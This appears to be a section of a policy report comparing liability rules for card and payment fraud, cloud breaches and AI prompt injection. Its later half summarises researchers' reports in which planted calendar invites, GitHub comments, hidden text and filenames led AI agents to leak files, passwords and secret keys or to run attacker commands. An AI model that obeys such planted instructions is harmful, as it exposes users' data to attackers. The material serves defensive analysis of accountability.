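The American rule goes back to a case in which Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals and Citibank insisted that she must have. The judge ruled that Citibank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove this. Since then, an American bank has had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless it can prove the claim is an attempted fraud. British banks told customers who complained that they must be lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card.

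Customers could look after their cards and PINs, but only the bank could find faults in its software or catch dishonest staff. In one Norwegian case, a thief took 18,000 kroner with a stolen card whose limits should have stopped him at 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to pay the rest, and the victim had no way to find out why the limits had failed.

According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands grew careless under this rule, until epidemics of fraud made them more careful. American banks had much less fraud, and they spent less on security even though they had more to lose.

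Part of the explanation is that British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that the hardware's real purpose was to impress courts when customers complained. American banks in high-crime cities put cameras on their cash machines, which could show who had made a withdrawal. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that the difference in spending puzzled him until Varian suggested that the law had protected British banks from the cost of their own carelessness.

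Measured by money spent, the British banks made more total effort, but their customers were less safe. A company that expects a dispute over blame may buy whatever will help its case. An AI provider could likewise spend money on certificates and test reports that have little bearing on attacks.

American banks lost only about $15,000 a year each to customers who lied to get refunds, although British bankers warned that automatic refunds would bring many false claims. This suggests that dishonesty was a small problem, but it doesn't show whether having a right to a refund made customers less careful with their PINs.

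Anderson gives no national totals for fraud or security spending, and the countries differed in ways other than this rule. Still, the carelessness appeared in three countries that put the burden of proof on the customer. It is also what the theory of accidents predicts for a party that someone else protects from loss.

### The American chip-card rule of 2015

A chip makes a payment card very hard to copy because it produces a new code for each purchase. The chip protects a purchase only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Card fraud is therefore a weakest-link case, where making either the bank or the shop pay for all fraud losses can lead both to stop spending on chip technology.

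Before October 2015, the American bank that issued a card generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. The card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that this would change. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) describes the new rule as putting the loss on whichever side still relied on the magnetic stripe. In detail, it changed who paid in only one of four situations:

| Bank's card | Shop's terminal | Who paid before | Who pays after |
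|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Bank | Bank |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Bank | Bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Bank | Shop |
| Chip | Reads chips | Bank | Bank |

Suppose forged copies of chip cards cause $2,000 of losses a year at one shop, and a new terminal costs $600 a year. Under the old rule, the shop would have saved nothing by buying the terminal, so the bank's chips would have gone unused. Under the new rule, the shop saves $2,000 a year by buying it. The bank also gains from issuing chip cards, because each one either stops the fraud or passes the loss to a shop that hasn't upgraded. For the shop, this is in effect a due-care rule, and anyone can check whether the shop meets the standard by looking at its terminal.

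Card issuers and shops both upgraded to chip technology. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, reports that purchases in which a terminal read the card's chip rose from under 5% of in-person payments by credit card and ordinary debit card in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (PYMNTS, 2016) gives early results from Mastercard. By July 2016, 88% of the company's American consumer credit cards had chips, and counterfeit losses had fallen by 54% in a year at shops that had completed or nearly completed the switch.

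The longer record is less encouraging. Hayashi separated debit payments on networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, from those on networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally used PINs. The table shows fraud in cents per $100 of in-person spending.

| Type of fraud | Network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | Signature | 9.0 | 9.1 |
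| Counterfeit cards | PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | Signature | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards | PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 |

On the signature networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents per $100 in 2017 and then rose back to its original level. One likely reason is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Thieves copied the stripes with hidden devices on cash machines and fuel pumps, then made fake cards with deliberately damaged chips so that shop terminals would read the stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was about 0.1 cents per $100.

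Criminals also shifted to remote purchases, such as those made online, where chips don't prevent fraud. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the rule did not cause all of that increase.

Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that shops' share of fraud losses jumped after the change, and expected it to shrink as more shops bought terminals. Shops' losses did fall on the PIN networks after 2017, but on the signature networks they reached 7.9 cents per $100 in 2021, compared with 4.3 cents for the banks.

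The issuing banks had therefore shed part of their losses on the signature networks, but it is unclear whether they then did less to prevent fraud. The networks dropped the signature requirement in 2018 without replacing it with a PIN, and fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021. Hayashi thinks the missing PINs may explain why American rates are so high, but she did not test whether the new rule contributed to their absence. The signature networks had decided against PINs when they first introduced chips. The record does show that rewarding one control leads to its adoption, and that criminals then work around it.

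### Crimes that leave the loss with the victim

Tyler Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* (2025), argues that criminals have moved towards crimes that banks don't have to pay for. He sorted the losses that Americans reported to the FBI by who usually bears them. Between 2021 and 2023, losses fell from $915 million to $628 million for crimes where banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and rose from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion for crimes where they usually aren't.

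Moore had been a victim himself. In April 2024 he approved a false PayPal request for $789.99, believing his wife had bought something. He reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case after 18 minutes, on the grounds that he had made the payment himself. PayPal later sent him to his bank, which sent him back to PayPal, and neither refunded him.

His totals are weak evidence that liability makes intermediaries careful. About two-thirds of the larger figure comes from investment scams and fraud against businesses, often through fake invoices, where the sums are large whoever bears the loss. People whose banks have refunded them also have less reason to report a loss to the FBI. A better test would change the liability rule for one kind of crime and track what firms did in response, and Britain has come close to doing that.

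### Britain's equal split

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, perhaps to pay for a sofa that doesn't exist. Before October 2024, reimbursement in Britain depended mainly on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of victims' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firm that received the money usually paid nothing.

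Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most losses from scams that trick customers into transferring money, normally within five business days and up to £85,000. The firm that received the money must pay half the cost. Careless victims can lose their claim, unless they are vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a person's own accounts.

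Several parties can stop a scam. The sending bank can warn the customer or hold the payment, and the receiving firm can spot accounts that criminals use to collect money. Customers can check whom they are paying. Social media and telephone companies can remove the advert or block the call that starts the scam, but they pay nothing under either rule.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, covers the first year of the new liability. Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed many of them. The firms added monitoring, bought outside fraud-detection tools and set up specialist teams. Changes were largest where the new liability was largest, among firms that had not signed the code and in controls on incoming payments. At one non-signatory, the prospect of paying victims led the chief executive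 to review all its scam controls. The firm then built new detection models and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Frontier estimates the extra cost of fraud prevention at £31–41 million a year across the industry, plus £13–14 million for administration. Total effort therefore rose when liability was divided more widely.

The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, from its 2023 level. The next table compares firms by how much fraud they handled relative to their total payments before the rule.

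| Firms | Change in rate of scam money received | Change in rate of scam money sent |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest rates before | Down 52% to 94% | Down 43% to 88% |
| Five with the lowest rates before | Down 23% at best, with no fall at some | From down 36% to up 64% |

Frontier attributes this pattern to the rule, since the firms with the most to lose improved most. Part of the improvement may have other causes, because firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next whatever the rule, and some were catching up with controls that other banks already had. The interviews make Frontier's explanation more convincing than the table alone does, though firms have reason to tell a regulator's consultants that they responded to the rule.

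### Banks whose share fell

The British rule also reduced the stake of sending banks that had signed the code. These banks used to bear about 68p of each pound their customers lost to scams. In the new rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the losses it covers (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The receiving firm pays half of that, so the sending bank bears about 44p per pound. The two figures cover different sets of scams, but they suggest that these banks now have roughly a third less to gain from stopping a scam payment.

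This is close to what critics of sole accountability worry about, on a smaller scale, but the banks didn't obviously reduce their efforts. Signatories told Frontier that the rule had reinforced work already under way and sped up some of it. They also cited customers' trust and the expense of handling claims as reasons to prevent scams, and the rule hadn't halved either of these. A bank that receives as much scam money as it sends pays about 44p on each side, so its total stake went up.

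Some doubt remains because the rate rose by 64% at one or more of the five firms that had sent the least scam money. Signatories generally had lower rates than other firms, so this may have been a bank whose share had fallen. It may also have been a firm with so little fraud that a few large scams raised its rate.

Splitting the cost of claims between firms may have made them cooperate less on small claims. Some of Frontier's interviewees thought larger firms were reluctant to investigate low-value claims that a smaller receiving firm wanted to examine before paying. Plans to make firms share data in real time had also stalled. Sharing is worthwhile only once most firms take part, and small firms may spend more on it than they save.

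### Publishing results without making anyone pay

Frontier evaluated a second policy that bears on CoSAI's framework, which names accountable parties but sets no penalties. From October 2023 the regulator published how much scam money passed through the largest banking groups and how much they reimbursed, so anyone could see which banks were doing badly.

Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, and a few smaller ones felt some pressure from supervisors or the press. Most mentioned the figures only when interviewers asked, and Frontier found little sign that publication had changed their spending. Customers didn't noticeably leave the banks that did worst. But over much the same period, the same firms described liability for losses as a reason to invest. If AI companies behave similarly, publishing a chart of who is responsible for each control will change little unless someone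 also pays when a control fails.

### Careless customers and displaced fraud

The regulator sees no sign that full compensation made customers less careful, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. Rejections are a poor measure of caution, though, because banks told Frontier that they found the standard of care hard to apply. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey for the regulator in which reimbursed victims said they had become more vigilant. The best reason to doubt that customers became careless is that only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025. This result may not carry over to AI, because a retailer that signs a contract with a chatbot developer will know exactly what compensation it can claim.

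Some fraud moved to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses on these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Before counting this increase, Frontier estimated that the rule had a net benefit of £17–29 million a year. When it attributed the whole increase to the rule and also allowed for scams that victims had yet to report, the estimate fell to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because scams would probably have grown without it.

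UK Finance, the banks' trade body, accepts in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that victims do better under the rule but doesn't think it is stopping fraud. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported the trade body's total for 2025 as £576.4 million, up 19% on the year before. Frontier dated each scam by when the payment happened and counted only those reported within six months, whereas UK Finance dates scams by when the bank closed the claim and includes payments abroad and by businesses. Many investment scams take more than a year to come to light, so some of the claims closed in 2025 were for scams that began before the rule did. In its reply to Frontier, UK Finance (2026) objected that counting by payment date misses these slow scams, which it says are growing fast.

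The most recent figures are harder to explain by delay. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that scam losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, and that cases rose by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quite soon because the goods don't arrive. Quarterly reimbursements by firms under the rule also reached their highest level in early 2026. The rule may still be holding losses below what they would have been without it, but losses are no longer falling as they did in its first year.

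UK Finance wants the firms where scams begin to do more. Online platforms were the starting point for 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 and telecoms networks for 16%, and each accounted for a third of the money lost. UK Finance represents the firms that now reimburse victims, so it has an interest in this view. The Payment Systems Regulator also wants technology and telecoms companies to do much more, and plans to publish data on which platforms criminals use. These calls for more action don't show that platforms cut their efforts after the reimbursement rule took effect in October 2024. Platforms had no duty to reimburse victims before the rule and still have none.

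### Singapore's order of liability

Singapore did include telecoms companies in its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024. The framework covers phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake website to collect someone's login details and then takes their money. It doesn't cover scams in which victims knowingly send the payment themselves, which are the main focus of the British rule.

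The framework assigns each loss entirely to one party, considering them in a fixed order. Investigators check the bank first, and it pays the full loss if it neglected any of its listed duties. These include sending instant alerts, imposing a 12-hour wait on risky actions after someone activates a new digital security token, and giving customers a switch that freezes the account. If the bank met all its duties but the telecoms company neglected one of its own, such as filtering out text messages with known phishing links, the telecoms company pays the full loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

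This is a due-care rule that assigns liability in a fixed order. Each company can avoid paying by meeting a published checklist, and customers still have a reason to be careful. But the order weakens the telecoms company's incentive to comply, because it pays nothing when the bank has also failed. Suppose a telecoms company lets through a message that leads to a S$10,000 theft. If banks neglect a duty in 40% of such cases, the company can expect to pay only S$6,000 on average. The problem disappears if banks always comply, and the threat of paying the whole loss gives them good reason to.

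There is little evidence yet on how well the framework works. Singapore's police recorded scam losses of about S$1.1 billion in 2024 and S$456 million in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than in the first half of 2024. In most cases, the victims had made the transfers themselves. The framework doesn't cover those transfers, so the fall is almost no evidence of its effect.

### Cloud services and the Snowflake thefts

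Cloud companies have long split responsibility for security with their customers. In Amazon's version, the provider handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer handles security "in" it. As in Microsoft's division for AI, the customer's share shrinks as the provider runs more of the service, but customers generally still decide who may log in.

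Snowflake stores and analyses data for other businesses. In the spring of 2024, thieves logged in to many of its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated and helped notify about 165 organisations that might be affected. The thieves took records of nearly all AT&T mobile customers' calls and texts over about six months of 2022. They also offered for sale what they said was data on 560 million Ticketmaster customers.

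Malicious software had collected the passwords from infected computers, in some cases as early as 2020. Mandiant found that the accounts didn't use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. It also found that some of the passwords still worked years after they were stolen, and that the customers had not restricted which networks could connect. Preventing these failures was the customer's job under the usual division of responsibility, and Snowflake said it had found no evidence of a flaw or breach in its own platform.

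However, Snowflake had made the most useful of these controls, multi-factor authentication, awkward to apply. Users had to enrol themselves, and a customer's administrator had no simple way to require it of everyone. Duties were clearly divided, and the customers who were accountable could have prevented the thefts, but Snowflake had still left out a cheap feature that would have made prevention far more likely.

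Nobody changed the formal division afterwards. Snowflake changed its product, under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity:

- In July 2024 it gave administrators a setting that requires multi-factor authentication for all their users.
- From October 2024 it turned the requirement on by default for people using newly created accounts.
- In December 2024 it announced that it would stop accepting a password alone from anyone, in stages ending in November 2025. It later extended the timetable into 2026.

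Snowflake's customers still paid for much of the harm. In 2025, AT&T agreed to a $177 million settlement over two data breaches, including $28 million for the Snowflake theft. Victims also sued Snowflake, so it could not be sure that its customers' duty would protect it from liability.

### What safer defaults did

Microsoft has measured the effect of turning this control on for customers instead of leaving it to them. It reported that in December 2021 only 22% of organisations using its cloud login service had strong authentication, although it had been urging them to adopt it for years. It had already begun turning on a basic set of protections, including multi-factor authentication, by default for new customers. Most organisations given these defaults left them on, and in 2022 Microsoft said that organisations with the defaults had 80% fewer account compromises than its customers overall.

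Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification in 2021. It reported that account compromises among them fell by half.

The companies reported both figures themselves, and neither comes from a controlled trial. Organisations with Microsoft's defaults were often newer and smaller than others, and attackers may have been less interested in them. But the size of the effect is plausible. In a 2023 study of the company's business customers, Microsoft's researchers estimated that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by more than 98% even for accounts whose passwords had leaked, as in the Snowflake breaches.

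If customers chose worse passwords or watched their accounts less closely in response, the effect was too small to cancel the gain in these figures. The providers did not measure customers' effort separately.

### Who relaxed, who did more, and the likeness to AI

The clearest case of a party reducing its safety effort is the British banks that could blame customers for losses. Snowflake before 2024 is a weaker case, since it may have left authentication optional because customers found it inconvenient. In both cases, the party that bore the loss depended on a system the other party had designed.

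Shops after 2015 and receiving banks after 2024 clearly did more to prevent fraud once they became liable for losses. The worry about sole accountability is that companies will do less when they stop bearing losses, which these cases don't test. Only two groups provide evidence close to this, and both still bore part of the losses. Britain's sending banks mostly kept up their work. American card issuers may have let one kind of fraud grow, but they had chosen weak checks before their liability changed.

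Like the chip terminal, the limit on the furniture retailer's order-lookup tool is easy to inspect. A rule like the card networks' would be much harder to write for the model provider, because a model's resistance to planted instructions is not easy to inspect.

The two banks handling a scam payment in Britain are more like two filters in a row, because either can stop the payment and criminals adapt to both. Scam victims usually discover eventually that their money is gone, and payment records show which firms handled it, but a customer whose address leaks through a chatbot may never find out. A rule that takes effect only when victims file claims would therefore put less pressure on AI companies than on banks.

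The Snowflake case is the closest in structure to AI deployment. One supplier serves thousands of businesses, each business chooses its own settings, and a single change by the supplier protects them all. A platform provider could likewise ship its order-lookup tools to return only the signed-in customer's records unless a developer changes the setting. The comparison fails for the model itself, because multi-factor authentication stops nearly all thefts that rely on a stolen password, and no model provider has a setting that is as effective against prompt injection.

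## Who accepts responsibility for injection attacks in practice and in law

AI companies do not publish figures on prompt injection losses comparable to the figures available for card fraud and payment scams. Most public information about how these companies handle prompt injection comes from security researchers, who find a working attack, report it, and later describe how the company responded. The table covers six such reports.

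| Product | Reported | Company's answer | What it changed | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | October–November 2025 | Accepted | Blocked the agent from local files, then closed a gap in the block | 1Password added optional settings |
| Claude Desktop Extensions (Anthropic) | By February 2026 | Declined | Nothing at the time | Nothing reported |
| Coding agents (Anthropic, Google, GitHub) | By April 2026 | All three confirmed it | Anthropic and Google made narrow changes | Nothing reported |
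| Gemini (Google) | September 2025 | Declined | Nothing at the time | Rivals already filtered such text |
| Copilot Chat (GitHub, Microsoft) | July–August 2025 | Declined | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Grok (xAI) | June 2026 | None reported | Still leaking data in August | Nothing reported |

Six cases can't show how often companies refuse, because researchers have more reason to publicise a refusal than a quiet fix. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a security vendor complains that AI companies "almost universally" told its researchers that such flaws were not their problem. That claim may reflect the same bias.

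### Two companies and one browser

Comet is a web browser with an AI agent that can carry out tasks in the user's accounts. Researchers at the security company Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could make the agent send files from the user's computer to an attacker. The agent could also send the attacker passwords from 1Password, a password manager, if the user had left it unlocked. Zenity reported the attacks to the makers of Comet and 1Password.

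Perplexity blocked its agent from accessing local files. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, this block is in the browser's code, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Zenity found a way around it, and Perplexity released a second fix in February 2026.

Zenity reported that 1Password traced the flaw's root cause to the way Perplexity's browser carries out actions. In its notice, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), 1Password called the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and said the attack had not bypassed any of its security controls. It still added a setting that stops its browser extension from signing users in to their password vault automatically.

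So 1Password added a protection even though it blamed another layer. It had a strong reason to, because the stolen passwords would have been its customers'. But the protection was off unless users turned it on, and by default 1Password's extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours. Perplexity let users block the agent from sensitive sites, but they had to list the sites themselves. The Decoder warned that anyone who didn't change these settings was still exposed, although Zenity said Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem in the browser before the attack became public.

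### Flaws that companies left to users

Claude Desktop Extensions let Anthropic's assistant operate programs on a user's computer. The security company LayerX found that a calendar event could lead the assistant to run an attacker's commands. It estimated that the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model".

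Anthropic argued that users choose which extensions to install and give them permission to run without asking. A spokesperson said the security boundary is therefore "defined by the user's configuration choices", according to CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026).

Outside experts disagreed about this. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that agents exist to link actions, so the businesses using them should control which extensions they deploy. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, replied in effect that a security team can't set limits the product doesn't offer. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a protected environment for its coding product but left it out of this one.

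The least-cost avoider test helps here, but nobody has published the numbers needed to apply it. If 10,000 users each spent ten minutes reviewing their permissions, the total would be about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. LayerX's Roy Paz thought a repair would take Anthropic weeks and require a full redesign. The two options might therefore take similar effort at first. However, users would have to repeat the review with every new extension, and many would make mistakes. A repair by Anthropic would protect them all, but the agent would be less useful if it had to ask permission more often.

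Anthropic has since made auto mode, its protection against prompt injection, the default in another product, its coding tool Claude Code (Willison, 2026). Willison also reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger soon found an attack that got past it.

Microsoft and GitHub likewise relied on a decision by the user. The security company Tenable found that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, could follow instructions in a file's name. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor said this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a setting in which users mark a project as trusted, should prevent it.

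Tenable also had trouble finding anyone to receive its report. It wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025, and GitHub directed it to an outside reporting service that Tenable couldn't use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the product's public files now listed Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, as the recipient of such reports, and Microsoft opened a case that day. A named owner would have saved four weeks, as CoSAI would predict, but wouldn't have changed the answer Tenable received.

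### A control that rivals already had

In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that Google's Gemini would act on text that human readers couldn't see. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports Google's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. FireTail disagreed because Gemini could read users' email and calendars.

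Grok and DeepSeek were also vulnerable, but ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude resisted the same attack because they cleaned the incoming text. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* adds that Amazon had published security guidance on the problem, and that FireTail advised organisations to consider cutting off Gemini's automatic access to email and calendars. FireTail also built a way to detect such attacks in records of a model's activity, according to Cyber Security News.

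Three companies therefore treated this filter as their responsibility, while Google left the risk to users. All four run finished assistants, so the difference can't be due to the layer each company fills. A court or contract might base a standard of care on what competitors do, because a company would find it hard to argue that a filter is impractical if three competitors already run one.

### Narrow repairs and missing warnings

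The researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested three agents that help programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Comments planted on the site could make each agent reveal secret access keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the responses:

- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid the researchers $100 and stopped its agent from using one tool.
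- Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's prompt.
- GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the product's architecture.

Guan objected that Google's agent still had the same tools, and that Anthropic should have limited its agent to the tools it needed for a security review. In his account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Anthropic said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Yet Anthropic changed the product and added security advice to the documentation. A company can accept a report, pay for it or remove the cause without doing the other two.

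None of the three companies issued a public security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so people using older versions didn't know they were at risk. This may also explain why the table shows so little action by other layers. A business that had built one of these agents into its own product could have restricted the agent's access to keys, but only if it had known about the flaw.

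Unclear division of work can't explain every delay. xAI trains Grok and runs the assistant, so it had nobody else to wait for. Yet SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking users' data two months after the company learned of a flaw. Microsoft learned of a set of flaws in its Copilot assistant in December 2025, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* criticises how long the company took to deal with them.

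Most of these disputes were between a vendor and its users. None shows a model provider or application developer reducing its safety effort because another party had become accountable. Zenity's report comes closest to a test, because 1Password could have left the whole repair to Perplexity but didn't.

### What companies will pay to hear about

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw, and its rules show which flaws a company considers important. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a prompt injection against Copilot if the results "only affect the attacker". It also excludes patterns of flaws that it is already seeking a general solution for. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft rejected several claims about Copilot because the effects stayed within the user's own session and exposed nobody else's data.

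Google initially excluded jailbreaks when it began paying for reports of AI flaws. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to judge, and that it is difficult to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak. Google's later programme covers prompt injections that harm someone else. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the examples of unlocking a person's front door and sending a summary of their email to the attacker.

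So both companies look mainly at who suffers the harm. The planted review on the furniture retailer's site would qualify under that test because it sends a customer's address to a stranger. A user who talks the model into giving dangerous instructions might not, even though the eventual victims would be other people.

A bounty also gives a company little financial reason to prevent attacks. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan's team a total of $1,937 for its findings. The payments did not commit the companies to compensate anyone whose keys an attacker stole.

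### Whether developers add their own safeguards

No sound survey or audit shows how many application developers rely on a model's built-in safeguards and how many add their own. This matters because a developer that adds no safeguards can't cut back on them when the model provider becomes accountable.

The only evidence on this question is impressions from people in the field. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, writes that many developers respond to prompt injection by adding rules to the system prompt, such as telling the model to ignore instructions on websites. He recommends this but says attackers can usually get around it, and that the better fix is normally in the application's design. Assured (2026) reports a similar view from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which argues that calling prompt injection a bug leads organisations to look for a fix that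 doesn't exist.

Thacker's example also shows why a simple survey could be misleading. A developer that had added a sentence to its prompt could truthfully say it had its own safeguard, but that safeguard would work only if the model obeyed the sentence. An auditor would have to check the code for limits such as the one on the retailer's order-lookup tool.

Even listing the companies involved can be hard, because companies in AI supply chains often document little about whom they depend on, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. The paper distinguishes four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The researchers who staged the attacks above asked vendors mainly to prevent real ones. Victims of a real attack would want compensation, which CoSAI's framework leaves to contracts and the law.

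### The EU's new product liability rules

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. Liability is strict, so injured people need to show only that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them.

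A finished AI product may have several makers in this sense. The developer is the manufacturer of the chatbot, and the model provider may be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the chatbot defective, an injured customer can claim against either company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that, under the directive, companies responsible for the same damage are liable "jointly and severally". The customer can therefore collect the full amount from either company, which can then try to recover part of it from the other.

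Several other provisions bear on prompt injection:

- An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.
- A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.
- No company can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.
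- A component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the product that contains it.

The defence for component makers partly restores the division of responsibility by layer. If the chatbot leaked records because the developer had left the order-lookup tool unrestricted, the model provider could blame the developer's design. The developer would reply that the model should not have followed the instructions in the planted review. A court would then have to decide how much resistance the public is entitled to expect from a model, given that no model resists every attack.

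However, the directive would not help the retailer's customers whose addresses were leaked. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Neither a breach of privacy alone nor a purely financial loss qualifies. If a planted instruction made an assistant delete someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. Companies can't claim under the directive, so the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

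EU residents whose personal data is leaked can seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation. It too can require each company responsible for the damage to compensate the victim in full, unless the company proves that it was in no way at fault. A company that processes data for another is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the other company's instructions.

Joint liability matters most when one company can't pay. Suppose the earlier developer, worth $200,000, faces a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost $5 million, and a court would find the developer 70% at fault and the model provider 30%.

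| Rule | Developer pays | Provider pays | Victims go without | Provider's expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $200,000 | $1.5 million | $3.3 million | $15,000 |
| Joint liability | $200,000 | $4.8 million | Nothing | $48,000 |

A precaution that costs $10,000 a year and halves the risk saves the provider $7,500 under the first rule and $24,000 under joint liability, so it is worth buying only under joint liability. Joint liability also gives the provider a reason to check how its customers use the model. The provider might instead raise its fees for small developers or refuse to serve them, which would leave those developers with fewer models to choose from.

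### When a later company takes over the provider's duties

The EU AI Act comes closer to CoSAI's rule. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and fall mainly on the system's provider. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it does any of these things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
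- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the furniture retailer turned its chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the retailer would replace the original provider as the provider of that particular system. It would have to manage risks, keep records and make the system resistant to attack, and it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

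The original provider would still have to supply information, technical access and other help, which would be useful to a later company that can't retrain the model itself. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore avoid the duty by prohibiting such changes in its terms, and the later company would have to meet its own duties without any right to help under this provision.

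Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Even without such an agreement, companies that offer general-purpose models must tell developers what a model can and can't do. Those with the most capable models must also test these models against attacks and protect them.

These rules won't apply to most customer-service chatbots, because they aren't high-risk. The Act originally applied most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

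### American law

The United States has no general federal law that divides responsibility for AI between developers and deployers. Most claims depend on state law about negligence, contracts and defective products, and states differ on whether each defendant pays only its own share of the damages.

Under a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act, courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's part in the harm. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe it, the rule applies only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system strongly influenced. It would not cover a leak from a retailer's chatbot.

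Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still argue that another company was more to blame, so the law doesn't determine which person or company should bear the loss.

Of two bills introduced in Congress in 2025, one would increase AI developers' liability and the other would reduce it. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems. Deployers would face the same liability if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, provided the developers published certain information about how the products work. The professional would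 then be the main party people could sue.
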